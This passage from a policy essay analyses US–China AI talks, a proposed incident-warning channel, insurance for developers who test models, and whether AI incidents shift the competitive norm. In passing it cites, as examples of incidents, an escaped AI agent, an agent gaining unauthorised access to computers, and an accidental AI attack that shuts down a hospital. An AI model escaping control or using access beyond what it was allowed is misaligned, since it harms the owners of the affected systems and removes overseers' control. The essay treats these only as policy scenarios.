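The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not yet agreed on a limit. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. Each government said the dialogue was "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due by or in November. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text used "AI". *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, listed the same two commitments. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said that it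 "respects the US side's wording", but did not confirm Trump's claim that Xi liked the term.

The US and Chinese governments disagree about the purpose of the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the talks an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and wanted a central role for the United Nations (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The two governments can warn each other about an escaped AI agent without settling that disagreement.

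Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the two countries' AI dialogue within their economic and trade talks. China's commerce ministry said they had already held a first session in September. Including the dialogue in trade talks gives it senior leadership and a regular place to meet, but it also exposes AI safety to disputes over tariffs and chips.

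On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to use their next meeting to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the curbs as a threat to the improvement in relations.

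Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The next day Trump said he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

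Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers much more than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which was about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean approving every strike or only switching a system on, and neither country could easily observe which the other was doing.

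By late November, both governments had accepted a duty to talk and to warn each other of incidents, but they had not publicly accepted a duty to test, delay or limit a model.

### Safety without slowing down

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that narrow cooperation can be useful without requiring the United States to trust China, share its best models or slow its own development. Both countries depend on some of the same software and supply chains, so both benefit from containing an AI-driven cyberattack before it spreads. A country gives up little of its lead by warning the other of an attack, so the two can cooperate in this way even if they still fear falling behind.

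The argument is strong for incidents that spread slowly enough for a warning to help. Even then, the country that gives the warning may have to admit an embarrassing failure and reveal a weakness that attackers could use. Zhang and Du recognise this conflict. A government facing it might report only what its rival was about to discover anyway.

An incident channel also needs working institutions. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for passing on a report, and probably technical staff to handle these reports. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher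 threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The White House did not say in its announcement what would count as an incident.

American developers already have to report some incidents to California, but the federal government needs the information quickly if it is to warn China. The narrowest international duty, to warn another country about an incident, therefore depends on a domestic duty for developers to tell the federal government quickly, and the White House Accord does not impose one.

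Older communication channels between rivals have a mixed record. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. Officers met every year to review incidents, even when relations were bad, and such encounters became less common. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular meetings between technical staff may matter more than a telephone line, since either side can refuse to answer a call.

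Narrow cooperation does not stop a developer from cutting its tests to keep up. Zhang and Du treat the wider race as a prisoner's dilemma that cannot be slowed, but an agreement that both sides could check might change the payoffs. Incident reports could make such an agreement easier to reach, since they bring together the engineers who would have to design the checks. Both governments could also use the reports as an excuse to go no further. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

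### Insurance for innovators

Van de Poel and Sand propose insuring innovators to ease the fear that knowing about a danger will bring blame. That fear is partly about lawsuits. If a developer tests for a hazard and finds it, a victim's lawyers can use the results against the developer, whereas one that never tested can try to argue that it did not know.

The insurance has to be designed carefully, because people who do not pay for accidents have less reason to prevent them. Suppose a $20 million test lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss from 5 to 2 per cent. The test saves an uninsured developer an average of $30 million in losses, so it is worth doing. If an insurer covers the whole loss and charges every developer the same premium, the developer saves nothing by testing. If the developer pays the first 10 per cent of any loss, it saves only $3 million. The incentive returns if the insurer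 takes $30 million off the premium of a developer that can prove it ran the test.

An insurer that can inspect its customers does some of a regulator's work. It can also refuse to cover a company that knew of a danger and ignored it. Insurance can relieve companies of the fear that an honest mistake will ruin them, but careless companies should still bear some of the cost of their carelessness, and insurance cannot remove moral blame.

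Rivals might insure one another, an idea one expert raised in Saeri and colleagues' survey. American nuclear plants already do something similar. Each reactor's owner carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors share the excess, up to a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. An AI developer in such a pool would lose money when a careless rival had an accident, so it would have reason to demand inspections and to accept them itself.

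Insurers may not be willing to sell enough cover for AI. They have few past losses to estimate the risk from, one failure could affect thousands of customers at once, and no fund could pay for the worst catastrophes. In late 2025 some large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurance is therefore more promising for break-ins, fraud and faulty products than for the disasters that most worry developers' safety teams. Unless every developer has to carry insurance, developers would also still fear losing customers to a faster rival.

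### What might change the norm

Other arrangements can leave the competition norm in place, and officials who put speed first may then weaken a rule at the first opportunity. A norm can change when people see that caution protects something they already value. Three Mile Island changed the nuclear industry's norm in this way, and the AI incidents of 2026 may have begun a similar change among frontier developers. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was one of the two reasons Amodei gave for slowing down.

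Incidents can also strengthen the norm of competition. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, Trump called the release a "wake-up call" and said American industry should be "laser-focused on competing to win". An accident by a country's own company suggests that the technology is hard to control, while a rival's success suggests the country has been too slow. If a Chinese model caused the next serious accident, American politicians could take it as a warning about either AI or China.

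Trump's language on guardrails has changed. In September he said he was reluctant to add them because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. On 20 November he said of super intelligence that "it may be too super", and promised guardrails with Xi. He was under pressure over technology outages at the time, KJZZ reports, and that may have influenced him. But at the same briefing he urged communities to accept data centres and said he would not let American companies build them abroad.

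This is some evidence that the race narrative has softened, and weaker evidence that the norm of competition has changed. Trump offered guardrails that his main rival would share, which a change in incentives would explain just as well as a change in the norm. Bessent said the two countries could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". He treated safety as a responsibility of whoever leads, so keeping the lead remained the aim.

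A norm against being first can take hold in a competitive field, as it did in biology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and no government treated his work as a lead it had to close. Biologists had discussed the limits for years, and many agreed that such an experiment was premature. Copying him also offered little money or military power. AI developers could have the same discussion and publish a list of the capabilities they think nobody should build yet, but they would have much more to gain from breaking those limits.
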